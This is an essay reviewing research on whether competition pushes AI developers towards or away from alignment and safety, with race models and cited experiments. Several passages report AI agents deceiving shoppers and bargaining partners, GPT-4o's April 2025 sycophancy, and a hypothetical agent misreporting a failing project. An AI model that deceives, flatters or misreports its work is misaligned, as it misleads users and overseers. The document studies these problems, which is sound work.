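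Related experiments give mixed support. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning produced no statistically clear change in how often agents deceived. The rate rose by 2 points when the rewards favoured business results and fell by 2 points when they favoured honesty. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents made false claims even without permission to deceive. Explicit permission led to more false claims but did not help the agents win. In contests with several rounds, one group of strong models won 80 per cent of the time when the instructions did not mention deception and 66 per cent when they allowed it.

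### When somebody else bears the loss

A sales agent's customer is the shop, not the shopper, and the shop is also the agent's principal. If the shop meant its instruction to stay truthful, an agent that invents a silicone case has failed its principal. But if the shop cares only about revenue, the agent has done what its principal wanted, and the shopper is harmed. More single-single alignment would not help the shopper then, and the shop has no reason to look for a more honest product.

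Bargaining experiments suggest the same. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes bargaining agents strategically deceiving in simulated deals and warns that agents could do the same in real deals if people train them to maximise financial gain.

An online marketplace loses business if shoppers stop trusting its sellers, so its operator has a motive to discourage dishonesty even when an individual seller does not. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) proposes that operators use reputation penalties to make honesty profitable. Model suppliers can also refuse certain work. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on their election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, but it accepted the sales and social media tasks.

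### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Flattery from a model harms the same users who enjoy it. OpenAI has described how real users' approval helped to produce a more flattering version of GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT. The company released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

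OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably added to the sycophancy.

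The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions and released the model.

Over the next two days staff watched early usage, internal signals and further feedback, and by Sunday 27 April they had recognised the problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later promised to block a release over bad behavior even when user tests look good.

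Both pessimists and optimists about competition can cite this case, because OpenAI followed its customers' ratings and got a worse model, but the fault lasted only a few days. OpenAI's accounts don't mention any loss of customers, so we can't tell whether the market would have punished the company for keeping the update. The flattery was also blatant. A model that was only slightly more flattering would have looked just as good in the tests, and staff might not have noticed a reason to withdraw it.

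### How much flattery do people want?

Researchers have since asked people directly, in several experiments, to rate sycophantic models. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that did not simply take their side. Those who used the sycophantic model came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends, but they rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An expanded version in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covered three experiments with 2,405 participants. Participants rated sycophantic and other answers as about equally objective, as Fortune (2026) reported, so many of them may not have noticed the sycophancy.

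In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice.

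Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got a different answer. They had 1,500 people make decisions on subjects such as investment, giving and forecasting, some after chatting with an ordinary model and some after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic. On a five-point scale, people rated the more sycophantic model 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. People were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though the evidence for that difference is weak.

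These findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because the researchers compared flattery with different things. Cheng and Ibrahim and their colleagues compared it with models designed not to affirm the user, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with an ordinary commercial model, which already gave people 63 per cent more arguments for their first inclination than against it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) includes both comparisons. Participants' average satisfaction was 3.76 with a deliberately objective chatbot and 4.41 with an ordinary one, but satisfaction did not differ significantly between the ordinary chatbot and the sycophantic ones.

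So people seem to like about as much flattery as commercial models already provide, and not much more. Competition would then keep models moderately sycophantic without making them steadily worse. Conlon and Schwardmann's survey of 54 other models from eight companies fits this. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but there was no significant upward trend since 2024. Their participants also rated the newer GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than GPT-4o, a larger difference than the extra flattery made. A developer could probably reduce flattery a little without losing customers if its model was better in other ways.

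It is unclear whether people tire of being flattered. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions by people who had noticed sycophancy in ChatGPT. Some no longer trusted its judgement of their work, but loss of trust came up in only about 1.29 per cent of the discussions, and other users valued the validation. In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of a sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood but became less satisfied with their social lives than users of a neutral one. Three weeks is short compared with a subscription that may run for years.

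### The case that competition improves alignment

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Will Rinehart (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, disagrees with the pessimists about which way competition pushes developers. He argues that the pressure to release new models has also given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations and tries to draw out deception, sabotage, sycophancy and other misbehavior. A second model then scores the misbehavior. Scores for misaligned behavior fell sharply during 2025 even as models became more capable, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made progress. Rinehart quotes Leike, now head of alignment at Anthropic, as saying that "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on".

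Business customers have strong reasons to prefer aligned systems. A company that lets an AI agent change its software or handle its accounts pays for the agent's mistakes. It can test several products before buying one, and switch suppliers later. It will also give more work to an agent that stays within its instructions, so the developer of the better-behaved system earns more. For these customers, the alignment tax could be negative, meaning that alignment makes a product more valuable overall, even if some safety training has lowered scores on reasoning tests.

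Rinehart also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies learn what is safe mostly by trying things and correcting mistakes. Each correction adds knowledge that makes the next one quicker. If that applies to AI, companies will learn what is safe faster in a market where many of them release and repair models than in a more cautious one.

But Rinehart's evidence is audit scores, not purchases, contracts or renewals. Falling scores show that models now behave better under Petri's tests, not that customers caused the improvement. It could also come from developers' own concern or from fear of regulation. Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether", although it competes in the same market, so competition can't be enough by itself. And once developers use a score as a target, it may improve faster than the behavior it is meant to measure. Rinehart grants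 that the trend may not continue as models become more capable.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) argues mathematically that competition could serve users well even if no company's model is aligned. Suppose a user who can consult several models wants to maximise u, but one provider's model maximises u + b and another's maximises u − b, where b is a bias towards, say, one brand of medicine. The average of the two models' goals is exactly u. The paper proves that if some weighted average of the providers' goals comes close to the user's own, strategic competition between the providers can give the user the full benefit of a perfectly aligned model.

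The condition fails if every provider is biased in the same direction, because the biases can't cancel out. For example, no average of u + b and u + 2b equals u. Flattery seems to be such a case, since all the models in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey leaned towards the user's first inclination. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the result to many users with different goals and finds that it can fail when providers have to offer everybody the same model. Personalised models avoid that failure, although OpenAI has seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse.

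### Reliable enough for whom?

Critch described reliability as close to the only thing that matters when companies decide whether to deploy a technology. Christiano pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with Critch's stories, in which companies adopt less aligned systems because they are more capable. Critch replied that companies need reliability to pass a threshold but don't keep improving it for its own sake. He expects the threshold to be whatever level lets each system's owners keep or increase their competitive advantage. That level could be far below the one needed to keep people safe in a world full of such systems.

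For example, a delivery company might need a scheduling agent that gets 99 jobs in 100 right, because its staff can fix the remaining one. It would have no reason to pay a rival supplier more for 99.9. The company also wouldn't count it as a mistake when the agent sends lorries through a residential street at night, unless the residents could make the company pay. Both suppliers would have worked hard to reach 99, so the market's early years would look just like the progress Rinehart describes.

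Christiano's worry applies even when buyers want real reliability and would gladly pay for more of it. They can reward only what they can assess, so they may be content with a system that merely appears to do well, believing it is reliable. An agent that writes convincing reports about a failing project could keep its contract longer than one that admits the failure.

Data on prices and renewals would help show whether Rinehart or Critch is right. Rinehart's view predicts that buyers will keep paying for better-behaved systems after their own basic needs are met. If Critch is right, buyers should pay little or nothing extra beyond some level of reliability, and that level should be higher where owners are liable for harm to outsiders. Audit scores would be more useful if auditors separated faults that hurt customers from those that hurt other people. Customer demand should lead developers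 to fix the first kind faster, whereas a developer acting on conscience would have reason to work on both.

To test Christiano's view, a supplier could randomly give customers one of two systems whose work looks equally good on delivery but differs in quality when experts inspect it a year later. If customers renew both at the same rate, they are paying for how the work looks on delivery rather than the quality experts find later. Suppliers could also track for a year or more whether users of a less flattering model stay. Outsiders would have trouble running such tests because the companies hold the data. Critch and Christiano left their disagreement about deployment open, and Critch noted that confidentiality agreements cover much of the relevant information.

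## Why would a race lead developers to spend less on safety?

Competition to be first can also lead a developer to cut safety work, largely regardless of its customers' tastes. If the first company to build some very powerful system takes most of the reward, a company that spends time and money on safety may lose that reward to a faster rival. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of such races, in which the prize is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. The modellers assume that less safety effort makes a disaster more likely. Their models can explain why a developer would spend less on safety, but the modellers have to guess how much more dangerous its system would be as a result.

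### A leader with a rival close behind

Much of the later work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

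Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level just below s − d. Winning is then worth about s − d to the laggard, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. It undercuts the leader if

s − d > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > d/e.

The leader can therefore keep its lead only if its safety is no higher than d/e. If d is at least as large as e, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

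With a lead of d = 0.2 and enmity of e = 0.8, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.6 would lose. The laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of just under 0.4, compared with 0.12 if it let the leader win. If the leader cuts its safety level to 0.4, the laggard can still win at just under 0.2, which is better for it than the 0.08 it would get by losing. The laggard stops gaining only when the leader drops to 0.25, because it would then have to run the project at a safety level of 0.05 to win, and it would get the same 0.05 by losing. The leader therefore wins with a 75 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.4, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.5 and still win.

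Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with d as the gap between the two most capable. Both teams in the example would prefer the leader to be fully safe, because the leader would then get 1 instead of 0.25 and the laggard 0.2 instead of 0.05. But if the leader slows down, it can't trust the laggard to stay behind.

### More teams and more information

To work out the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ. The higher µ is, the more skill matters relative to corner-cutting. They then compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows the capabilities of all teams.

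When nobody knows any team's capability, all teams choose the same safety level, s. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth e × s to that team. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, teams choose full safety. Doubling the number of teams can therefore halve the safety level.

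The table gives the chance of disaster according to their formulas when µ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every column, partly because the two best of five teams tend to be closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent.

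Giving teams more information can increase the risk. A team that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to cut corners on safety, since a small cut will probably not change who wins. When everyone can see that two teams are nearly level, a small cut can decide the race. The risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. It can be higher when they know only their own capabilities than when they know everyone's, or the reverse. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, for example, the risk is 78 per cent if teams know only their own capabilities and 67 per cent if they know everyone's.

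Recommending secrecy on this basis would be rash. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager in which revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners all but guarantees victory.

### A toy contest

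A simpler contest, invented here as an illustration, separates the effect of numbers from differences in skill. Each of n identical firms puts a share x of its budget into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is proportional to its spending on speed, and if it wins, it avoids disaster with probability 1 − x. The prize is worth 1, so firm i expects

xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) / (x₁ + … + xₙ).

Suppose n firms each spend a share x of their budgets on speed. If one firm spends slightly more, its chance of winning rises at the proportional rate (n − 1)/(nx), and its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins falls at the proportional rate 1/(1 − x). The firm gains nothing by changing its spending when these rates are equal, which happens at x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1). Each firm therefore spends 33 per cent of its budget on speed when there are two firms, 40 per cent when there are three and 47 per cent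 when there are ten. The chance of disaster is also x, so it rises with the number of firms.

A firm with nine rivals gains proportionally more from speed than a firm with one. If it doubles its spending on speed, its chance of winning nearly doubles, from 10 to 18 per cent, whereas a firm with one rival would go only from 50 to 67 per cent. But a monopolist needs to spend only a token amount on speed, so most of the increase in risk comes with the first rival, and the share spent on speed never passes one half. Reducing ten firms to three would be a drastic policy, but it would lower the risk in this contest by only about 7 percentage points.

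### Racing for a prize of negative value

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) analyse a race in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to bring an existential disaster.

They also find that once the market exceeds a critical size, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in a Harris School of Public Policy account (2026) that a disaster would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

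The toy contest also has a critical size if a disaster harms every firm, including the losers, by as much as the prize is worth. Each firm then spends a share (n − 1)/(3n − 1) on speed and has an expected payoff of (3 − n)/(3n − 1), which is zero with three firms and negative with more.

| Firms | Speed share if a disaster only destroys the prize | Speed share if it also costs every firm 1 | Each firm's expected payoff with that extra cost |
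|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 40% | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 43% | 27% | −0.09 |
| 10 | 47% | 31% | −0.24 |

If all four firms race to build AGI, each expects a payoff of −0.09, so all of them would be better off if nobody built it and each got 0. But a firm that dropped out while the other three continued would expect −0.27, because it would face the same danger with no chance of the prize. Each firm therefore stays in. This would explain how the head of an AI company can sincerely warn about AGI and still spend billions on building it, although an executive who didn't believe the warnings would do the same.

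According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), even a much larger catastrophe would not slow such a race. In that model, the loss appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy. In the toy contest, by contrast, the extra loss lowers the speed share of two firms from 33 to 20 per cent, because a firm can make its own victory safer. A firm that fears disaster has reason to be careful only to the extent that its own care reduces the danger.

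Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that several policies can help in some circumstances, including mergers, control of resources, binding commitments and a cautious public project. They find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical market size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because the firms have enough to invest in both speed and safety. Many proposals would limit access to computing power, which could make the race less safe in such a market. Regulators would have to know whether the market was above or below the critical size, which depends on what firms privately expect to gain from AGI.

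A firm can gain by committing to spend less on speed, because its rival will respond by spending less too. In the original toy contest with two firms, suppose one could bind itself to spend 28 per cent on speed instead of 33. The other's best reply would be 32 per cent. The first firm's payoff would rise from 0.333 to only 0.337, while its rival's would rise to 0.363, so each would prefer the other to commit. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that some firms may call for industry-wide rules for a related reason, since common limits ease the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a public project that put safety first could also lead private firms to be more careful.

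### Releasing too early or too late

In these races, a disaster ends the game, but many faulty products can be withdrawn. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a system now or test it privately and perhaps release it later. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for the harm for which the firm is liable. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market after its rival enters.

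For an example, suppose each system has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe. A safe system earns 1 in each period if it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its owner 4.5. Releasing now has an expected first-period value of 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. Suppose also that private tests are perfect, that both systems are safe with probability 72 per cent, and that firms care equally about the two periods. The firms would then make more money between them by waiting. The formulas of Choi and colleagues give these payoffs per firm:

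| Market share kept by the first firm | Both wait | Release alone | Wait while the rival releases | Both release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

At 70 per cent, releasing early is better whatever the rival does, so both firms release and each ends up with less than if both had waited. This is the same dilemma as in the table of careful and careless developers. At 55 per cent, both wait. At 60 per cent, each firm does best by matching its rival, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues call early release in such cases a race driven by fear of missing out. Neither firm would want to release first if it were confident that the other would wait.

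Firms are more likely to race when their technology is similar. If two systems share the same foundations and one is safe, the other probably is too. The firms are therefore more likely to end up competing for the same customers, which makes an early lead more valuable.

But close similarity between the two systems can also make firms release too late. Suppose the systems are always safe or unsafe together, the chance that they are unsafe is 25 per cent, and private tests catch only three unsafe systems in four. Suppose also that a firm that releases first keeps 60 per cent of the market. If both release now, each expects a profit of 0.19, against 0.13 if both wait. But if only one releases now, the other learns from that release whether its own system is safe, and expects 0.30, while the early firm expects only 0.08. Both therefore wait. Competition has made them release later than would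 be best for their combined profits, though the delay may benefit the public if an accident would do a lot of harm to outsiders.

Making firms pay for accidents helps, but may not be enough. For a single firm, Choi and colleagues show that liability should equal D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm and C is the benefit to consumers for each unit of profit. If an accident would do 90 units of harm and consumers gain 2 for every 1 the firm earns, the firm should pay 30. Full liability would make the firm too cautious, because it doesn't receive the benefits to consumers. With two firms, even the correct liability leaves each with a reason to get ahead of the other. Policymakers would also have to reduce the advantage of being first or the similarity between systems. Where they can't, Choi and colleagues see a case for regulating release directly.

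### Cheaper computing and whom to subsidise

Jensen and colleagues model firms that can buy as much computing power (compute) as they like and divide it between performance and safety. Higher performance raises a firm's chance of winning but can make its system harder to keep safe. Performance is p = BXₚ^β and the odds of avoiding disaster are s = AXₛ^α p^(−θ), where Xₚ and Xₛ are the compute used for performance and safety. The exponent θ measures how much higher performance reduces safety, and it is negative if higher performance makes safety easier.

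When firms are identical, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a price cut leads firms to double their spending on both safety and capability. The odds of avoiding disaster are then multiplied by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). If θ is 0.5, odds of 9 to 1 improve to about 10.7 to 1. If θ is 1.5, they worsen to about 7.6 to 1. A tax on compute would have the opposite effect, making disaster more likely if θ is 0.5 and less likely if θ is 1.5.

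A small subsidy to a single firm can make the race more dangerous, but a very large one can bring the risk close to zero, because once rivals have no real chance of winning, the favoured firm can use its subsidised compute for safety. This assumes that the firm wants only to win. If it also values better performance for its own sake, it may keep pursuing performance after its rivals have given up.

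Jensen and colleagues find that when performance strongly damages safety, a moderate subsidy is safer if it goes to the more productive firm than if it helps the rival catch up. Closing the gap would intensify the race, just as a smaller d does in Armstrong's model. But at the highest values of θ they examined, giving no subsidy was safer still.

Helping the more safety-conscious firm can backfire because, if it gets ahead, its less careful rival may cut safety to keep up. Helping the careless firm instead relieves the pressure on it, and the careful firm won't cut its own safety by much. Jensen and colleagues found that helping the careful firm was reliably better only if the firms had very different beliefs about how hard safety is to achieve and only the winner could cause a disaster. They found these patterns by solving their model at many chosen values, and did not prove that they always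 hold.

### When developers copy success

Developers may choose a strategy by copying whoever is doing well, as they tend to do in evolutionary models, rather than by calculating which is best. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) compares developers that always take precautions with developers that never do and that work v times as fast. In a short race for a large prize, if the risk of disaster is between 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v), unsafe development spreads even though developers would do better if all were safe. If skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed, that range is 50 to 83 per cent. Above it, unsafe developers fail so often that safe developers win out.

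In the model, unsafe development is better for everyone when the risk of disaster is below 50 per cent. This result is questionable because a disaster in the model wipes out only the gains of the developers who took the risk. In a long race, where steady income matters more than the final prize, developers can even take precautions that the low risk doesn't justify. Cimpeanu and colleagues also found much less unsafe behavior when a few developers had many connections and most had few, so influencing the well-connected developers might be enough to change the rest.

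### Changing the assumptions

The pressure to cut corners comes from the assumption that safety work slows a developer down. Suppose instead that, in the toy contest, every dollar spent on safety adds as much speed as 20 cents spent on speed directly. Two firms would then put 17 per cent of their budgets into pure speed instead of 33. They would put in nothing if each safety dollar added 33 cents' worth of speed, while ten firms would need 47 cents' worth to do the same. The alignment tax therefore doesn't have to disappear for a race to become safe, but it has to fall further when there are more competitors. Methods that improve safety and reasoning together, such as some of the reinforcement learning described earlier, would add speed in this way, but making a system wait for a person's permission probably wouldn't.

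Sharing the prize also weakens the pressure. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong's model a promise by every firm to give part of an enormous profit to chosen causes. In the earlier example, the leader was 0.2 ahead with an enmity of 0.8. If firms regard money going to those causes as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, and all of them pledge half the prize, the leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.4. If they pledge five sixths, the leader can be completely safe. Its expected payoff then rises from 0.25 to 0.67, and the laggard's from 0.05 to 0.53. Both gain despite giving away most of the prize, because a disaster would probably have destroyed it otherwise. But the firms would have to believe beforehand that the winner would keep its promise, and a winner powerful enough to ignore the courts might not.

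The value of being first is uncertain. Choi and colleagues point to advantages from early users' data, the cost to customers of switching, and the use of a company's own models to build the next ones. They also cite work by Hagiu and Wright suggesting that the data advantage may be weaker where rivals can get the same data or where extra data soon stops helping. In Choi and colleagues' model, releasing early loses its strategic benefit if latecomers can win back half the market.

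The results on market size depend on where new firms get their resources. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors assume that firms share a fixed total, so each new firm adds a competitor and leaves the others poorer. In a small market, both effects make firms less safe. If a newcomer brings its own money and computing power, the other firms don't become poorer, so risk should increase less. In a market above the critical size, such a newcomer should increase risk more than one that takes a share of the fixed total, because new money there makes the race more dangerous.

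Armstrong's model also gives each team only one decision. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that firms in the model therefore can't watch one another. For example, a leader can't slow down for a month, see whether its rival does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't.

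## When do rival developers hold back, and would an agreement help?

Companies that can watch one another may each hold back, without a contract, for as long as the others do. This restraint lasts only if racing is dangerous enough to the companies themselves and none of them can secretly build a large lead. Where it fails, a limit on development that binds every competitor could take its place. None of the agreements that AI companies and governments reached in 2026 contains such a limit.

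### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow as the firm moves further above the threshold.

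Each firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by β for each unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r.

Racing means both firms develop at full speed whatever happens. Under pacing, what they do depends on their positions. If they are level and below the threshold, they race up to it and then advance with it at speed g. If they are level and slightly above it, they pause until it catches up, but if they are far above it, they keep racing. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may then stop and wait, either at once or after going a little further.

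Suppose that the firms start level, exactly at the threshold, and that each earns 1 a year. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) a year, and the discounted total is

1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow at the higher rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. With a constant hazard λ (the yearly rate at which disaster strikes, given that it hasn't yet), the total is

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

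Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger, which is true when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. Slowing down together benefits the firms only if it reduces the hazard by at least that much. When the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

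If α − β is 0.2, g is 0.5 and r is 0.3, pacing is worth five years of current profit. Racing is worth 6.7 years at a hazard of 0.05, 5 at 0.1 and 3.3 at 0.2. A hazard of 0.05 means roughly a 5 per cent chance of disaster in each year of racing, yet both firms would still rather race, because they count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about harm to everyone else, they would prefer pacing at a lower hazard.

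### When both firms prefer restraint and still race

Even if both firms would earn more by pacing, neither can make that happen alone. If each firm's best reply to a rival that always races is to race too, then racing is an equilibrium, meaning no firm gains by changing only its own behavior.

Suppose a firm is slightly ahead and has just reached the threshold, and its rival will race no matter what. If the leader slows to speed g, it avoids the hazard for a while but gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth. It would give up only (1 − g)(α − β) if both firms slowed, because the rival would take fewer of its customers. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. Pacing is an equilibrium when the effective hazard is at or above (1 − g)(α − β), the same level at which pacing becomes worth as much as racing.

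If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the two cutoffs in the example are 0.15 and 0.1.

| Effective hazard | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 0.12 | 5 | 4.5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 5 | 3.3 | Pacing only |

An agreement would have a different effect in each row. At 0.05, a promise to pace forever would not hold. A firm that races gets at least 6.7 whatever its rival does, because the rival can at most race too, and a slower rival only increases the firm's profits. Somebody outside the industry would have to enforce the agreement against both firms' wishes.

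At 0.12, an agreement could work without penalties. Each firm needs only to believe that the other will pace, and that either would start racing if the other did. The loss from slowing alone can be small in this range, but it still gives each firm a reason not to go first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then races again, ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced throughout.

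At 0.20, a firm with a slight lead would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did. Racing therefore can't last, and the firms don't need an agreement to stop it.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because firms that stay at the threshold then give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.06. At a hazard of 0.05, where only racing could last before, pacing then becomes possible but not certain. If the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed.

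An agreement that would have held at the threshold may fail if the firms negotiate it after two years of racing. Systems already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, so firms that have gone too far may prefer to carry on. In the example, level firms facing a hazard of 0.20 will pause only if safety research can catch up within about 19 months, and at 0.12 they will wait less than six months.

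Cooperation between the firms doesn't guarantee safety either. Fudenberg and Koh show that sufficiently patient firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing. Each firm accepts the other's risky turn in return for its own.

### Hidden progress

Developers often have more capable systems internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider firms that see a rival's progress only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that exceeds the pace both were keeping can then race for the whole lag before its rival responds. Once both are racing, the rival can't close the gap, so the first firm keeps its lead and the extra profit until a disaster occurs.

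With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.12, their formula implies that pacing can last if the lag is at most about 2.4 years. At a hazard of 0.105, where the firms only slightly prefer pacing, the lag can be at most about six months. Below 0.1, pacing fails even without secrecy. At 0.15 or above, pacing can last with any lag, because the danger alone deters a firm from racing.

Transparency therefore looks better here than in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where it could increase the risk. When firms can respond later, knowing one another's capabilities lets them punish a rival that speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an independent evaluator working inside each company could provide this information, such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests advanced AI systems. The evaluator would have to share some of its findings with rivals, since a report that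 stayed inside the company wouldn't shorten the lag.

The two firms in the model also know exactly where the safety threshold is, but real companies have no agreed measure of how far alignment research has come. If one company sincerely believes the research is six months further along than its rival thinks, the pace it considers safe will look like cheating to the rival. With more than two competitors, each company has more rivals to watch and more chances to misread one.

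### What a common rule could add

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three companies racing each other with the same three following a common rule. The race covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company puts 5 per cent of its computing power into safety research and divides the rest between customers and capability research.

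A company gains in two ways from faster research. It reaches the end of the period sooner, and it is more likely to win a commercial prize, which Gan calls the contest. A one-year head start over two level rivals raises its chance of winning from 33 to 55 per cent. But faster research also leaves less time for safety research, which makes a catastrophe more likely, and a catastrophe at any company would destroy the stakes of all three. Each company counts only a third of the danger it adds. Gan calls the neglect of the other two thirds the hazard externality.

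In the baseline, saving a month is worth 2.75 per cent to a company, with 0.25 coming from finishing sooner and 2.5 from better odds in the contest. Because the company counts only a third of the danger, it accepts another month of delay only if that month improves the industry's chance of avoiding catastrophe by three times that, or about 8.3 per cent. Under a common rule, all three companies slow down together and nobody's odds change. Together they would then accept a month of delay that improved the chance by as little as 0.25 per cent.

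| Arrangement | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
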